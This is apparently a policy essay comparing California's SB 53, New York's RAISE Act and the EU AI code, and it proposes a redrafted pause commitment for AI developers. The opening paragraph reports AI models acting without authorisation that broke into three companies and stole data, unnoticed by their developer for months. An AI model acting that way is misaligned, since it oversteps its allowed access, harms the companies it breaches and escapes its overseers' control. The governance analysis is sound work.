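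The law's reporting duties have a large gap. They did not cover the first hacks by AI models acting without authorisation in 2026, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The statute counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone, so it will often not cover a model that breaks into another company and steals data. Developers may also fail to notice such incidents. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic learned that its models had broken into three companies only when it reviewed its records months later.

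New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law and takes effect in January 2027. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in July 2025. Developers who sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
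| Who writes the framework | The developer | The developer | The developer, following steps in the code |
| Rule on stopping | None beyond what the framework promises | None beyond what the framework promises | Signatories proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable |
| Maximum fine | \$1 million per violation | \$1 million, then \$3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

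For a developer with \$20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum European penalty would be \$600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The European code also contains the closest thing to a legally backed pause commitment. The developer still sets its own criteria for what is acceptable, but must do so in advance and show them to a regulator.

New York's original maximum fines were ten times higher, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But the state's financial regulator has broad power to write rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), so New York may be able to tighten its requirements without passing another law.

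The Carnegie Endowment's report on putting SB 53 into practice calls the approach "trust but verify". Developers design their own safeguards and publish the evidence for them, and the government checks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail required in frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make. This choice could decide whether the duty to follow one's framework can be enforced, because nobody can prove a breach of a promise to take "appropriate" measures. More detail makes a breach provable but may commit developers to tests that are obsolete a year later.

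Singer and colleagues also want stronger outside evaluation and better information on serious incidents. They are broadly sympathetic to the law, and several contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports.

Analysts disagree about whether disclosure is enough. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that SB 53 only makes developers disclose their intentions, when catastrophic risks call for verified compliance. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. AEI's argument is a good reason to keep lists of technical tests out of statutes, but it doesn't justify letting developers verify their own compliance.

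Illinois's AI law, signed in July 2026, requires yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law does not require them.

In November 2026, California's government recommended that the state set baseline standards itself, require independent testing both during training and before release, and gain the power to order a shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations are not yet law.

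### Do penalties lead companies to promise less?

A developer that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to put less in it. Anthropic's thin compliance document looks like an example. OpenAI has also split its promises between a legal document and a voluntary one. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and the EU, while its Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond them.

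In its legal document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough. But OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so an attorney general would have a hard time proving that the company had judged wrongly.

The split leaves some commitments outside SB 53's rule on explaining changes, which applies to the compliance framework. When Anthropic announced that framework, it wrote that the law ensures such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as models improve or competition grows. Two months later it dropped its pause commitment. It did so openly, but the rule did not cover that commitment, which was in the other document.

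Still, the fine doesn't explain the split well. If \$1 million is too little to deter a breach, as critics of the law say, it is also too little to deter a company from making a promise. The company's lawyers are more likely to worry about publicity from a state lawsuit, or about private plaintiffs who could use a proven breach against it. There are also innocent reasons for having two documents. For example, OpenAI's voluntary framework defines catastrophic risk differently from the law. The law also didn't cause Anthropic to drop the pause commitment, because staff were discussing that change months before the law passed.

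Some legal limits also apply to the voluntary policies. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, wherever they make them. A developer that publicly claimed to be following its voluntary policy while ignoring it could be liable unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith, though no court has yet tested this.

On balance, penalties probably do lead companies to promise less in the binding document. The better remedy is to keep the penalties and set minimum standards. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, proposes that the federal government hold every covered developer's framework to such standards. Gallagher suggests a model from accounting, where an expert nonprofit, rather than the companies being audited, writes the rules under a federal regulator's supervision. A minimum also makes a promise less of a competitive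 disadvantage, since rivals have to meet it too. Above the minimum, companies would still have a reason to promise cautiously.

### A pause commitment, redrafted

A typical vague commitment might read, "We may pause development or deployment if we judge that a model's risks are unacceptable." The company decides what is unacceptable, whether the model has reached that point, and what to do about it, so it could keep this promise without ever pausing.

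The redraft below uses illustrative numbers.

1. Trigger. We will stop training a model, and will not release it or use it internally, if tests cannot rule out that it would give an amateur substantial help in making a biological weapon and the safeguards in our published list are not working. We will test every three months. A missed test counts as a failed one.
2. Judge. An outside reviewer with the same access as our staff decides whether the trigger has been met. We cannot dismiss the reviewer during a three-year term. If there is no decision within 30 days, we may ask a second reviewer, but the model stays on hold.
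3. Notice. We will announce within three days that the trigger has been met.
4. Exemption. Our board may vote to continue anyway. It must publish its reasons, its evidence and the safeguards it will keep at least 14 days before the exemption starts. The reviewer will publish an opinion alongside.
5. Price. For each exemption we will pay 10% of a quarter's revenue to a fund for safety research that we do not control. A trustee will hold the first payment from the day we adopt this pledge.
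6. Expiry. An exemption ends after 90 days. The board may renew it once, at double the price.
7. Return. Before an exemption starts, we will publish dated steps for finishing the missing safeguards. When it ends, the hold applies again until the reviewer confirms that they work.
8. Orders and contracts. If the law compels us to act against this pledge, we will do only what it requires, and the pledge applies again when the order ends. We will not sign a contract that requires us to break it.
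9. Changes. Any change that weakens this pledge takes effect twelve months after we publish it.

The trigger is worded "cannot rule out" because Anthropic's biology tests were inconclusive, and a trigger that required proof of danger might never have applied. The default in the second clause addresses a weakness that the Institute for Security and Technology found in a proposed federal scheme. The government evaluator in that scheme cannot block a release, and developers may go ahead if it misses its deadline, so an understaffed evaluator would hardly restrain them. The reviewers might come from the independent verification organisations covered by a recent California law.

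The last clause, which guards against an early rewrite, may be the most important. If the company included the pledge in its SB 53 framework, ignoring the twelve-month delay would probably count as failing to follow that framework. The fine would be small, but the attorney general would have a clear case.

Suppose the reviewer finds on 1 March that the trigger has been met, and the company announces it on 4 March. On 10 March, a rival releases a stronger model with weaker safeguards. Under Anthropic's 2024 exit clause, that release might have let the company relax its safeguards for as long as the rival stayed careless. Under the redraft, the hold stays in place. If the board publishes its reasons on 12 March, the exemption can start on 26 March and ends on 24 June, or on 22 September with the one renewal allowed.

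A company that earns \$2 billion a quarter would pay \$200 million for the first exemption and \$400 million for the second. It should pause for a quarter if that would cost only \$100 million, but if pausing would cost \$1 billion, it will pay for the exemption. Outsiders will then learn roughly how much the company thinks is at stake, which they couldn't learn from a statement about competitive pressure.

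The draft works poorly if the rival is still ahead in late September, because the company must then stop or openly break its word. Based on the trade model, it will probably break its word if it expects to stay behind. A longer exemption would only postpone this. It could help if the main American developers all accepted the same clause and the same reviewer, but one strong rival outside the group would bring the problem back. It also seems unlikely that any developer would sign the redraft alone, since none has kept a much looser pledge.

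**A government demand.** Suppose instead that the Pentagon wants the model while it is on hold, and threatens to cut the company off from government work. A threat is not a legal order, so the company can refuse, or its board can vote for an exemption and pay. If the government compels the company under a law such as the Defense Production Act, and the courts uphold the order, the lapse is forced. The company pays nothing and returns to the pledge afterwards.

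The redraft bans conflicting contracts because SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A developer could therefore escape the state's penalties by signing a contract that required it to hand over the model, and then say that it had no choice. Under the redraft, signing such a contract is itself a breach. California might be unable to punish that breach once the contract existed, but the trustee should still be able to pay out the money, because that duty comes from a private agreement.

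Secrecy is harder to deal with, since a classified order could forbid the company to announce anything. A reviewer with a security clearance could at least confirm that the order existed and check when it ended. The company could also state every quarter that no exemption or order was in force, so people would notice if the statement stopped, though the government might forbid that too.

The redraft also does not protect the company from retaliation. Its fixed rules could help executives negotiate by letting them show that giving in would be slow, public and expensive. But in 2026 the Pentagon objected to a supplier setting any limits on military use, and a pledge that is harder to change might have made the Pentagon more hostile.
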